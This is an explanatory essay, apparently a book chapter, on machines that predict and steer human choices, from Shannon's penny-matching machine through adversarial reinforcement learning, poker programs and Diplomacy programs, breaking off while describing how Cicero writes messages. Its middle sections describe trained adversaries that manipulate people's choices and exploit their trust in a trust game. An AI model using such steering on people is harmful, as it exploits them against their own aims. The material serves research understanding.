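Let $p$ be the probability that the person picks left and $q$ the probability that the machine guesses left. The machine wins if both are left or both are right, so its chance of winning is

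$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If $p$ is one half, the machine's chance of winning a round is $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $q$ is. However much memory and computing power the machine uses to choose $q$, it will win only half the rounds in the long run. A machine that guesses at random is protected from the person in the same way, so random play is the equilibrium strategy, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. Poker programs rely on a far more complicated version of this protection.

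To get this protection, a player must pick each side equally often and make each pick independent of everything that happened before. Someone who alternates between left and right meets only the first condition, and Shannon's machine would soon beat them in every round. *Mind Reader*, a course project by Satat, tested the guarantee with a program that combined 26 predictors, some based on Shannon's and Hagelbarger's rules, and gave more weight to those that had done well so far. In a game to 500 points against a simulated player who picked at random, the program was wrong half the time and the game lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds.

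People find it hard to play at random. Tian and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to play two games of 150 rounds each against a program. In one game the program chose at random, and in the other it used a model of the player that it updated after every round. The games came in random order, and the volunteers didn't know that the program had two strategies. The average score stayed close to zero when the program chose at random, but the program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers when it used the model. If all the volunteers had chosen at random, the chance of such a lopsided result would have been about four in a million. So nearly all of them had habits that a program could find within 150 rounds, even though any habit could only hurt them.

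Satat noticed that people seemed to do better in their first game than in later ones. He suspected that they were less engaged in the first game and therefore played more randomly, which would mean that trying harder to outwit the machine makes a person easier to predict. He had too few players to be sure.

### Winning three rounds out of four

A player who knows Shannon's rule and keeps the same record as the machine can do much better than break even. When her last two responses in the current situation match, she knows what the machine will predict, so she is certain to win by doing the opposite. Her last two responses there now differ, so the next time she is in that situation the machine guesses at random and she has an even chance. In that round she repeats her latest response, which creates another matching pair and lets her win with certainty the next time the situation occurs.

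In each situation, her responses follow the sequence repeat, repeat, change, change, and so on. She is certain to win half of her rounds and wins half of the others, so in the long run she wins 75%. No strategy does better against this rule, because after every certain win, the machine guesses at random the next time the same situation occurs.

The player has a causal model of the machine, so she can predict how each of her responses will change its next guess. She doesn't need to understand what the machine is for or why Shannon built it. Because the machine has no such model of her, it records her responses as if they were habits, and she can choose them to produce the record she wants.

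A program can also beat Shannon's machine without being given his rule. Breazu and colleagues wrote one that finds the longest run of recent rounds that has occurred before and predicts that the opponent will do what they did after that run last time. It won all ten of its 200-round games against Shannon's machine, by an average of 113.7 to 86.3. Its share of about 57% was well short of the 75% available to someone who knows the rule, and was no higher after 200 rounds than after 50.

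More suitable statistics could close this gap. If a program recorded what Shannon's machine guessed whenever the opponent's last two responses matched, its records would soon show that the machine always predicts the same response again. But a person would have to choose to count this, or the program would have to try many tables and keep the ones that worked, as Satat's does.

Shannon's machine could deal with the expert player in the same way. Suppose it also recorded, for each situation, what she did the last few times her two previous responses had matched. She changed every time, so the machine would start to predict the change, and she would lose the rounds she had been certain to win. She would then have to work out the new rule and how to beat it. The machine could respond by keeping another count, still without representing her as someone who is trying to win. But a player who knows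 the rule can beat any machine whose guesses are predictable. Only random guessing would protect the machine completely, and it would also remove the machine's advantage over everyone else.

### Counting habits and reasoning about them

Shannon wrote in his memo, as quoted by LiteratePrograms, that his machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, had analysed the game mathematically. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his schoolmates' marbles by judging how clever each opponent is and using that to guess whether they are holding an odd or an even number. He expects a simple boy who has just won with an even number to switch to odd, and a slightly cleverer one to think of switching, decide that it is too obvious, and stay with even.

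Unlike Poe's boy, who has a model of how his opponents think, Shannon's machine only counts what they do. Tian and colleagues gave their program something like the boy's method, using cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player assumes that the opponent will repeat their last choice and responds to that. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes level 1, and so on. After each round, the program updated its estimates of the person's level and of how wins and losses changed that level.

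In a game with two options, though, each level is just a rule for repeating or changing the last choice. A level-0 player repeats after a win and changes after a loss. Level 1 always changes, level 2 changes after a win and repeats after a loss, and level 3 always repeats. Level 4 is the same as level 0. Renaming the levels A, B, C and D and removing every mention of reasoning from the code would not change the program's guesses. The psychology helped the researchers decide which statistics to collect, and the program guessed from those statistics alone.

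Their experiment also doesn't show that the psychology improved the results, because they compared the program with random play and not with a simpler machine that counts patterns. They found that the program scored about as well against people as against simulated players that fitted the model perfectly, and took this as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about human decisions. This evidence is weak, because players with different habits could lose by the same margin.

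So a machine needs only more statistics to track a person's counter-strategy in this game. Statistics are enough because the machine's mistakes do little harm, like the retention program's. If a new player takes over halfway through, the old player's record can make Shannon's machine lose at most one round in each of its eight situations before the new player's record replaces it. But the machine starts with an empty table. It has to see a person in the same situation twice before it can make any prediction there, and filling the whole table takes at least eighteen rounds. Poe's schoolboy could make a good guess in the second round by judging his opponent's cleverness.

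Neither machine planned further ahead than the next guess. Each machine's wins and losses influenced what people did afterwards, and the eight situations partly captured that influence, but neither machine lost rounds on purpose to make later picks more predictable. Exploiting that influence would require a different kind of machine, such as a neural network trained to steer people's choices.

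## Steering people's choices with a model of their past choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to influence people's choices, whereas the penny-matching machines only predicted them. Each program, called an adversary, controls what happens to a person during a simple task, such as which choices earn a reward, and learns to push the person's choices towards a target. It trains on a model of how other people behaved in the same task, so its training can be finished before it is used on anyone.

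### Practising on a substitute for people

Dezfouli and colleagues first fit a recurrent neural network to records of people doing the task without an adversary. The network processes events one at a time and updates a set of numbers, its internal state, after each one. From the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen, it predicts the probability of each action the person might take next. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the actions people actually took.

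The researchers then freeze this network and train the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary usually has access to the network's internal state. It chooses the next reward, the network produces a simulated person's response, and the adversary gets a point if the response matches the target. Training increases the total points over the whole task, so the adversary can learn to give up points early to gain more later. This can take hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run on people.

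When a real person takes over, the network stops choosing and only updates its internal state after each of the person's actions. The adversary uses that state to decide what to do next. The state is very small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for people choosing between two squares, eight for a test of self-control and three for a game about trust. In the trust game, the adversary therefore receives only three numbers summarizing a person's history, plus her latest move and the number of the round.

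### Three tasks

| Task | People whose records trained the network | People who faced the adversary | Limit on the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards for each square | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% for even choice |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | A fixed number of each signal | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with signals in random order |
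| Trust game | 232 | 209 when it maximised its own earnings, 155 when it equalised earnings | Repayments of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | Higher earnings, or a smaller gap, than with random repayments |

In the first task, a person chooses 100 times between two squares and sees a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary sets which squares would pay. It has to assign 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it can't give the target square more rewards than the other.

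The adversary gets around this limit by placing the other square's rewards in rounds when the person is unlikely to pick it. Suppose she picks the other square in 30 of the 100 rounds. If its 25 rewards fell at random, she would find seven or eight of them. If the adversary puts them all in rounds where she has only a 10% chance of picking that square, she will find two or three, and the square will look nearly worthless. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly, then used up the other square's rewards once the simulated person had settled on the target. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in the round right after such a try.

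These tactics are specific to how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary drew 73.4% of the algorithm's choices to the target. Both adversaries lost most of their advantage when the researchers swapped their opponents. The one trained on human records drew 55.2% of the algorithm's choices, and the one trained on the algorithm drew 58.1% of the choices made by the network that imitates people.

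In the go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare signal makes up 10% of 350 trials, and the adversary decides only when those trials occur. This adversary received no information about how the person was responding. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people in the records had made more mistakes on them, but it still spread them out, probably because people would stay alert through a short cluster. People made about two more errors each as a result, an increase of 23%. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that such a simple task gives an adversary very little to exploit. The adversary also needed to know very little about people, mostly how often they make mistakes at each stage.

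The trust game has ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can invest any part of them. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the adversary, which decides how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible still has to repay enough to attract investment. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. If a person invests only 4 units, for example, the adversary receives 12 and may return 9, leaving her 5 units better off. If that persuades her to invest 16 in a later round, the adversary receives 48 and can keep 36 by returning 12.

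Another adversary, trained to make both sides' total earnings equal, also built trust early but repaid more. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either random repayments or the adversary that maximised its own earnings. The same method can therefore steer people towards a fair result or exploit them, depending on what the adversary is rewarded for.

### What the adversary had instead of reasons

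Nothing in the training refers to what people want or why. But the adversary uses the network to compare what a person would do after each of several possible rewards, which makes the network a causal model and not just a table of frequencies. In the trust game, the network could learn cause and effect from records because the repayments in them were random. If a human trustee had repaid trusting people more, the records could have been as misleading as the company's logs of phone queues and cancellations.

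The adversary may also have put people in situations that the records don't cover well. It looks for sequences of rewards that work on the network, and some may work only because the network is wrong about people. In the task with the two squares, the adversary steered 76.4% of the network's choices to the target square, but only 70% of real people's. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to differences between these people and those whose choices trained the network. They kept the network small partly to reduce the risk of errors in unfamiliar situations.

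*Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of such adversaries, uses a network with four units to find which part of people's behaviour changes. In the task with the two squares, the adversary significantly shifted only the states the network moves towards when choices go unrewarded. This is consistent with the tactic of making the other square look empty.

A program can produce the same bias without a fitted model. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote a rule by hand for an international competition that used this task, with the same 25 rewards on each side. They based it on the idea that people enjoy finding and following a pattern. Their program rewards the target in a regular sequence, with gaps that slowly lengthen. If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops, and it restarts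 only after she has returned to the target for a while. The program places most of the other side's rewards in rounds when she seems committed to the pattern.

In a competition with 3,521 participants, the two versions they entered drew an average of 69.8% of choices to the target, more than any other entry. Dezfouli and colleagues achieved almost the same result, although nobody compared the two programs on the same group of people. The competition's organisers wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice shape behaviour better than psychological principles. In their report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, they favour the quantitative models, which is hard to reconcile with the success of a rule based on a psychological hunch.

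The winning program's designers understood that people like patterns, but the program itself does not represent this. It only checks recent choices and places rewards accordingly. In the work of Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, the adversary found its tactics without anyone first needing to understand why they would work.

Participants wanted to collect as many rewards as possible, and the steering frustrated that plan. Under the pattern program, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6. The difference was worth about three cents, so people had little reason to try hard to find out how the rewards worked, and they encountered the program only once. These experiments are good evidence that a machine can exploit people's ordinary habits of learning without a model of their reasons, but much weaker evidence about people who know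 they have an opponent and have something important to lose.

### The air-hockey robot

The air-hockey goalie from Stanford faced an opponent that changed its aim after every shot. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) explains how the goalie learned to anticipate and influence those changes. One network compresses the goalie's experience of the last shot into a short list of numbers. Another uses these numbers to predict what will happen to the goalie during the next shot, including its reward. Because accurate predictions depend on how the shooter will play, training turns the list into a summary of the shooter's next strategy, even though nobody tells the goalie what that strategy is.

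The goalie then uses this summary to choose its movements. If training rewards it only for the current shot, it learns to anticipate the shooter. If training rewards it for a long series of shots, it can also learn to steer the shooter, because how it blocks now affects where the next shot goes.

A simulation shows this difference. A program chases a hidden target over many rounds. Between rounds, the target moves one step around a circle, in a direction that depends on whether the program ended the last round inside or outside the circle. A program trained to do well in each round gets as close to the target as it can, but one trained to do well over the long run sometimes stops short or overshoots to keep the target near where the program starts each round.

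Against the robot shooter, a goalie that moved at random blocked 18% of shots, and one trained by a standard method without the summary blocked 44%. The goalie with the summary blocked 91% of the last 100 shots. It also earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and it got the shooter to aim left 41% of the time. Against a version trained only to anticipate shots, the shooter aimed left, middle and right equally often. The shooter never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so no goalie could have raised the share of shots on the left much above half.

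The goalie steered a robot shooter, but nobody showed that it could steer a person. Against a person, Xie and colleagues tested a version that only anticipated shots. It blocked 29 of 40 shots from one expert player, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard method. Such a difference would be unusual by chance, but it comes from a single player, who aimed away from the last block as the robot shooter did. Stanford HAI attributes the goalie's weaker performance against a person to the imperfections of human movement, but the version tested did not try to steer the player's shots. The version that steered had learned to stop the puck with the edges of its paddle, which failed too often when people shot imperfectly. The researchers had planned a study with at least ten people, but the pandemic limited their access to the laboratory.

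Xie and colleagues call the summary a "latent strategy" and sometimes describe it as the other player's intention. They say their method influences the other player without working out its reward function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve. The goalie therefore doesn't need to represent the shooter's wish to score. The method does assume that the other player's strategy is predictable, which they consider reasonable for people but not for every opponent.

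### One model for many experiments

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a separate network and a new set of records for each task. Centaur is meant to be a single model that can predict people's choices in any psychological experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe it as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) of human cognition. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, on Psych-101, a large collection of records from psychology experiments.

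*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the model, accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions in the test data well and does remarkably well on a set of prediction tests that its developers call the "cognitive decathlon". It disputes two conclusions that it attributes to Binz and colleagues: that the match in behaviour is a sign that the model resembles the mechanisms of human thought, and that Centaur is a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

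A model's success at predicting a person's choices is weak evidence that it reaches them the way the person does. The penny-matching program that sorted players by their levels of reasoning made exactly the same guesses as a few rules for repeating or changing a choice would have. A very large model has many more ways to reach the right prediction, and some of them may have nothing to do with how the person decided.

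One possible shortcut for a model is to ignore the instructions participants were given. Suppose a record contains an instruction to collect rewards, followed by fifty choices. Those choices may be enough to predict the next one, because people tend to repeat what they have just been doing. If the experimenter then tells participants to avoid rewards from the next round on, they will reverse their behaviour immediately, but a model that has learned only how choices follow one another will keep predicting the old behaviour until it has seen several new choices. Good average accuracy on ordinary experiments can't rule out this weakness, because sudden reversals are rare in them.

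A machine that only has to defeat people's plans needs correct predictions, whether or not they come from a good theory of the mind. But an opponent can change what she is doing for a reason, just as the participant does when the instructions change, and a model that relies on the shortcut will then be wrong. In principle, a model like Centaur could replace the small networks in the method of Dezfouli and colleagues, which would remove the need for new records before each task. The adversary would then search for whatever changes the model's predictions most, and a broad model may have many errors for it to find.

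### Does predicting a planner take planning?

All these predictions concern single choices in short tasks. Some alignment researchers have argued that predicting a person's plans is different, and that a machine that does it well probably infers the person's goals. They reason that simulating someone's whole brain to predict what she will do over the next two weeks would take far too much computing power. It would be more practical for the machine to infer her goal and then use its own planning ability to work out how to reach it.

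One objection is that a program can forecast the weather without any special ability for weather, so a neural network might learn to predict planners from examples without anyone giving it the ability to plan. Defenders of the argument reply that people plan partly by deciding what to think about next. To predict how someone will solve a long mathematical problem, a machine may also have to break the problem into useful parts, and if it chooses badly, it will waste time on unhelpful thoughts. It might learn to do this in training without its builders knowing how it works, but it would still be planning. The defenders concede that recognising patterns may be enough to predict a person who thinks for only a minute.

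Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, provide some evidence on this question. Their method predicts people by estimating how long they think before they act. A common alternative, the Boltzmann model, assumes that people choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. If $R(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, the probability of choosing it is proportional to

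$$e^{\beta R(s,a)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose that two mazes each have an exit worth 2 points and another worth 1, but the better exit is much harder to find in one of them. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that a person will choose the better exit 73% of the time in both mazes, because only the values enter the formula. In reality, she may choose the worse exit in the harder maze because she stopped searching too soon. An observer who relied on the Boltzmann model could conclude that she had changed her mind about which exit she wanted.

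Jacob and colleagues instead run a planning algorithm and record what it would do if it stopped after each step. They call the number of steps a person takes her inference budget. If $p(b)$ is the probability that she has budget $b$, and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the algorithm chooses action $a$ when it stops there, the prediction is

$$\sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

The method finds the budgets that best fit her past actions. One run of the algorithm gives the answers for every budget up to the largest, so the search takes little extra computing.

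In the maze test, the method predicted 44% of actions correctly, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. But the actions came from artificial agents that Jacob and colleagues had built to plan in just this way, so the test shows that the method can recover such budgets when they exist, not that people have them. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers attributed the remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit, so even in this favourable case, how far an agent planned ahead was easier to infer than its preferences.

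The gains were much smaller with people. In chess, a network trained to imitate human moves predicted 42.1% of moves without searching ahead. Adding a search of fixed length raised this to 43.6%, and estimating budgets for different groups of players raised it to about 44.2%. The best rival method, which estimates how much players rely on search rather than on their first impression of a move, reached 43.8%. In a game where one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out, estimating budgets did not clearly improve accuracy. The budgets did reflect differences between people, since the method inferred longer searches for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move.

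The imitation network made about 95% as many correct predictions as the best planning model. This is evidence against the claim that predicting planners requires planning, at least when predicting one move at a time in a game with millions of recorded moves. The evidence isn't decisive, because the network may have learned something like planning during training, and we can't tell from its accuracy whether it did. The chess test also didn't require any model to infer a goal, since Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone was trying to win.

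An estimate of someone's budget could still help an opponent. According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob hopes an AI assistant could notice when a person is about to make a mistake and offer a better way. A machine could use the same forecast to set a trap. If a chess player usually looks two moves ahead, the machine can offer her a piece whose capture loses the game on the third move. It needs to know how far ahead she looks and that she likes to win pieces, but not why she plays chess.

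Knowing a person's goal matters more when the plan is longer. A machine that predicts each step with 44% accuracy, and whose errors are independent, will get all ten steps of a plan right about once in 3,700 attempts. But if it knows that a traveller is going to the airport, it can wait for her there without predicting her route. This is the most persuasive argument for modelling goals, and it requires the machine to model only her intentions, not her reasons for flying.

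The machine does have to infer the right destination. A traveller going to the airport and one going to a hotel beside it may take the same road until the last turning. If the machine mistakes one for the other, it can predict every step correctly until that turning and still wait in the wrong place.

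## Poker and Diplomacy programs

The penny-matching machines and the adversaries that steered people's choices first learned something about people. Libratus and Pluribus, two poker programs that beat professionals in 2017 and 2019, learned to play without records of human games. Neither tried to work out what its opponents were planning. The same approach worked much less well in Diplomacy, a board game in which players need allies. Programs became strong at Diplomacy only after researchers gave them a model of how people play.

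### Learning poker from regret

Libratus plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two cards that the other can't see, and in each of the four betting rounds a player can bet anything up to all their chips. The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many for any computer to go through. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) explains that the program therefore began with a smaller game, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only certain bet sizes. Libratus found a strategy for this game by playing against itself.

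The method is called counterfactual regret minimisation. The "regret" for an action is how much more the program would have won by choosing it if everyone else had acted the same. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the basic step with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. Suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, which is $1 better, and scissors would have won, which is $2 better. In the next game, the program chooses each sign with a probability proportional to its regret. If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds the new regrets to the old ones and adjusts its probabilities again.

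| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from game 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in game 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from game 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in game 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An opponent who knew this rule could do the same calculations and exploit the program's bias in every game, much as the expert player exploited Shannon's machine. So the program learns this way only by playing against itself. It updates both sides' strategies after each game and keeps the average of all the strategies each side has used. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium.

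Poker involves a series of decisions, so the program keeps separate regrets for every situation it can distinguish, based on its own cards and the betting so far. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a simulated hand against itself, at random to begin with.
2. It goes back over one side's decisions and calculates what every other action would have won. It can do this because it knows how the other side would have responded.
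3. It adds the differences to the regrets, giving more weight to situations that the cards and the other side's play make more likely.
4. It shifts that side's strategy towards the actions with higher regret, then does the same for the other side.

Kuhn poker, a tiny game that Neller and Lanctot also use, shows how bluffing can come out of these steps. Two players each put in one chip and receive one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. They can pass or bet one more chip. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins.

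Suppose the first player holds the 1, which can't win a comparison, and both players still act at random. If the first player bets, it wins one chip half the time and loses two chips half the time, an average loss of 0.5. If it passes, it loses 1.25 on average, partly because it sometimes matches a bet with a card that can't win. Choosing between the two at random loses 0.875 on average, so betting has a regret of 0.375 and passing has a regret of -0.375. After this update, the program always bets when it moves first with the 1.

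The other side's regrets then lead it to match bets more often. Once it matches them every time with a 3 and a third of the time with a 2, bluffing with the 1 loses one chip on average, the same as passing and giving up. The first side then gains nothing by bluffing more or less. The program has learned how often to bluff and to call a bluff by counting chips, without representing anyone as having a belief that a bluff could make false.

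### Why the opponent's intentions don't matter

Let $u(s,t)$ be the program's average winnings when it plays strategy $s$ and its opponent plays $t$, and let $s^*$ and $t^*$ be a pair of equilibrium strategies. By definition, the opponent can't gain by switching from $t^*$ to anything else. Every chip she fails to gain stays with the program, so

$$u(s^*,t)\ \ge\ u(s^*,t^*)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

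If the players take turns going first, neither has an advantage from the rules and the right-hand side averages zero, so the program can't lose on average. Greed, anger or a clever trap can affect the result only by leading the opponent to choose some strategy $t$, and the inequality holds for every $t$. Unlike random play in penny matching, an equilibrium strategy in poker will also usually win chips from an opponent who makes mistakes, even though the program doesn't look for those mistakes.

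Libratus's strategy only approximated an equilibrium. If it covered bets of $100 and $200, for example, a person could still bet $150. In the later rounds, Libratus responded to such bets by calculating a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, designed to leave the opponent no better off for having made the unexpected bet, whatever cards she held. Brown and Sandholm tested this technique on a small version of poker in which the program's strategy left out one of the three possible bet sizes. Without the technique, a perfect opponent could have won 1.465 big blinds per hand from the program, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. With it, she could still have won 0.119.

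In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands in 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game and shared a prize pool of $200,000. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands and beat each of the four individually. If the hands are independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.0002.

Libratus did collect one kind of information about the professionals, which was the bet sizes they used most in the first round of betting. Overnight, it computed better responses to some of the sizes that its strategy didn't yet cover. This is prediction from frequencies, but Libratus used it to find gaps in its own strategy and hardly at all to exploit the players' habits. Brown and Sandholm avoided exploitation because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habit becomes exploitable itself.

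### Six players at the table

The guarantee depends on the program receiving whatever the opponent loses. With three or more players, this may not happen, and the program can lose to someone who is playing badly. For example, one player's mistake might cost her one chip and the program two, while a third player collects all three.

Choosing an equilibrium is also difficult. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players on a clock face, the positions 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, and so do 3, 7 and 11. If one player picks 12 from the first equilibrium and the other two pick 7 and 11 from the second, the players at 11 and 12 end up side by side. The three positions are then not an equilibrium, even though each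 player chose a position from one.

Pluribus learned six-player poker by the same regret method, although nobody has proved that the method leads to an equilibrium in a six-player game. Producing the basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. In one of Brown and Sandholm's two experiments, a single copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, five copies played against one professional.

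| Match | Hands | Opponents | Program's margin per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, two players | 120,000 | 4 specialists | 147 | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus, five people | 10,000 | 13 professionals in rotation | 48, standard error 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one person | 10,000 | 2 professionals, 5,000 hands each | 32, standard error 15 | 0.014 |

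Facebook estimated that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand against five people if each chip were worth a dollar. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than the evidence for Libratus, because Pluribus played far fewer hands and poker involves a lot of luck. One of the two professionals who faced five copies of Pluribus lost by a margin that luck could easily explain. But the program won in both experiments, and it would be hard to attribute both results to chance.

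The professionals had an information advantage. Each player in the first experiment kept the same alias throughout, so they could study Pluribus's tendencies over 12 days. Pluribus had no data on who they were and never adjusted to them. Its results stayed fairly steady, which suggests that nobody found a serious weakness, although a longer match might have given them time to find one.

Pluribus had to allow for opponents who change their strategy. When it looked a few steps ahead, it had to assume something about how everyone would play after that. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that assumes its opponent will always choose at random will rate playing rock every time as highly as any other strategy. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every game. To avoid this error, Pluribus assumed that each player could continue with any of four strategies: the program's own basic strategy,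 or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

The poker program Pluribus is a partial answer to the objection that a machine that doesn't understand people will fail when they adapt. Pluribus had no information about why opponents might adapt, but it could still prepare for them to do so because the rules only let them fold, call or raise, whatever they were thinking.

### A strong player that makes a poor ally

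*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that self-play may have been enough in six-player poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate. Diplomacy offers many such opportunities. Seven players compete on a map of Europe for 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins. They write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Players make little progress without support from others, but the rules don't make anyone keep a promise to give it.

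In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA on the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, in which players communicate only through their moves. DORA learned entirely by playing against itself. In each position, it picked some promising orders for every player, calculated an approximate equilibrium among them, and used the result to improve its judgement of positions and orders. It also tried small changes to good orders, because a player can have more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders in a turn and a random guess is almost always useless.

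In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still far from an equilibrium, since a second program that the researchers trained only to beat it won about 90% of their games. Human experts had not found that weakness, and something similar later happened with Go programs.

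In the seven-player game, the researchers had one copy of a program play against six copies of another. A program that played as well as the others would score about 14.3%, a seventh of the total. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs that learned from human games, and SearchBot is much stronger than DipNet.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
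| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A separately trained DORA | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which was alone |

DORA scored more than an equal share against the weak DipNets, but less than half as much as SearchBot did. Against six SearchBots, it scored less than an equal share. Yet a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, so DORA was not a weak player. Even two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other.

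This is the same problem as in the lemonade stand example. A supported attack works only if the support order exactly matches the attack order. Suppose two allies can attack either of two provinces, and either attack will succeed if both choose it. DORA's copies might settle on one province during self-play, while people usually choose the other. Both choices are equally good among players who share them, but a newcomer used to the other choice will support an attack that nobody makes.

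DORA lacked knowledge of a convention here, and a table of frequencies can supply that. A driver in a new country needs to know which side of the road people use, but not the history behind it. The researchers trained another program with a similar method, but started it from networks that had learned from human games and kept taking its candidate moves from human play throughout training. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. The two training procedures also differed in other ways, so human data may not account for the whole improvement over DORA's 11.0%.

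These opponents were programs that imitate people, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that self-play also did poorly in games with several human players. A machine that needs people to cooperate has the same problem as DORA, even if its final aim is to defeat them. The imagined Go program, for example, can't bribe a player unless she recognises the offer and does her part.

### Keeping the search close to human habits

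A program that only imitates people will also copy their mistakes. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a method called piKL, which looks for better moves without straying too far from what people do. First, a network learns from human games to predict the next move. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the value of that action given how the others are likely to play, piKL chooses $a$ with a probability proportional to

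$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model from the maze example, with $\lambda$ equal to $1/\beta$ and an extra term, $\tau(a)$, for human habit. A larger $\lambda$ gives habit more weight. Suppose that people in some position defend 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that attacking is worth 0.1 points more than defending. With $\lambda = 1$, piKL attacks 22% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it attacks about 40% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it nearly always attacks.

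The researchers tested piKL on 226 Diplomacy games kept out of the training data. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network did, and it scored much higher when the two played each other. So taking account of what would benefit a player made the program stronger without making its predictions more or less accurate. This fits the chess results, where adding a search to an imitation network improved its predictions only slightly.

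*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applied this idea to self-play. The program, Diplodocus, started as a copy of the imitation network and then played against itself using a version of piKL. The model of human play that served as its anchor stayed fixed throughout training, so Diplodocus could improve, but training penalized it for departing from how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third.

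These programs model people by combining what players usually do in a position with the assumption that they lean towards moves that improve their score. That assumption is a simple model of intentions, and it lets the programs predict that players will avoid an obvious disaster even in positions that the records hardly cover.

### Cicero's predictions and promises

Cicero plays the full game, in which players negotiate privately in writing before each turn. Researchers at Meta trained it on 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website, about 40,000 of which included messages. It connects a planner to a language model through what the researchers call an intent, a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to.

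Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation, using an imitation network.
2. It corrects the predictions with piKL, so that moves that would benefit a player become more likely.
3. It chooses its own best move in response.
4. From the moves that its correspondent is reasonably likely to make, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
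5. The language model writes a message that fits this pair of moves.
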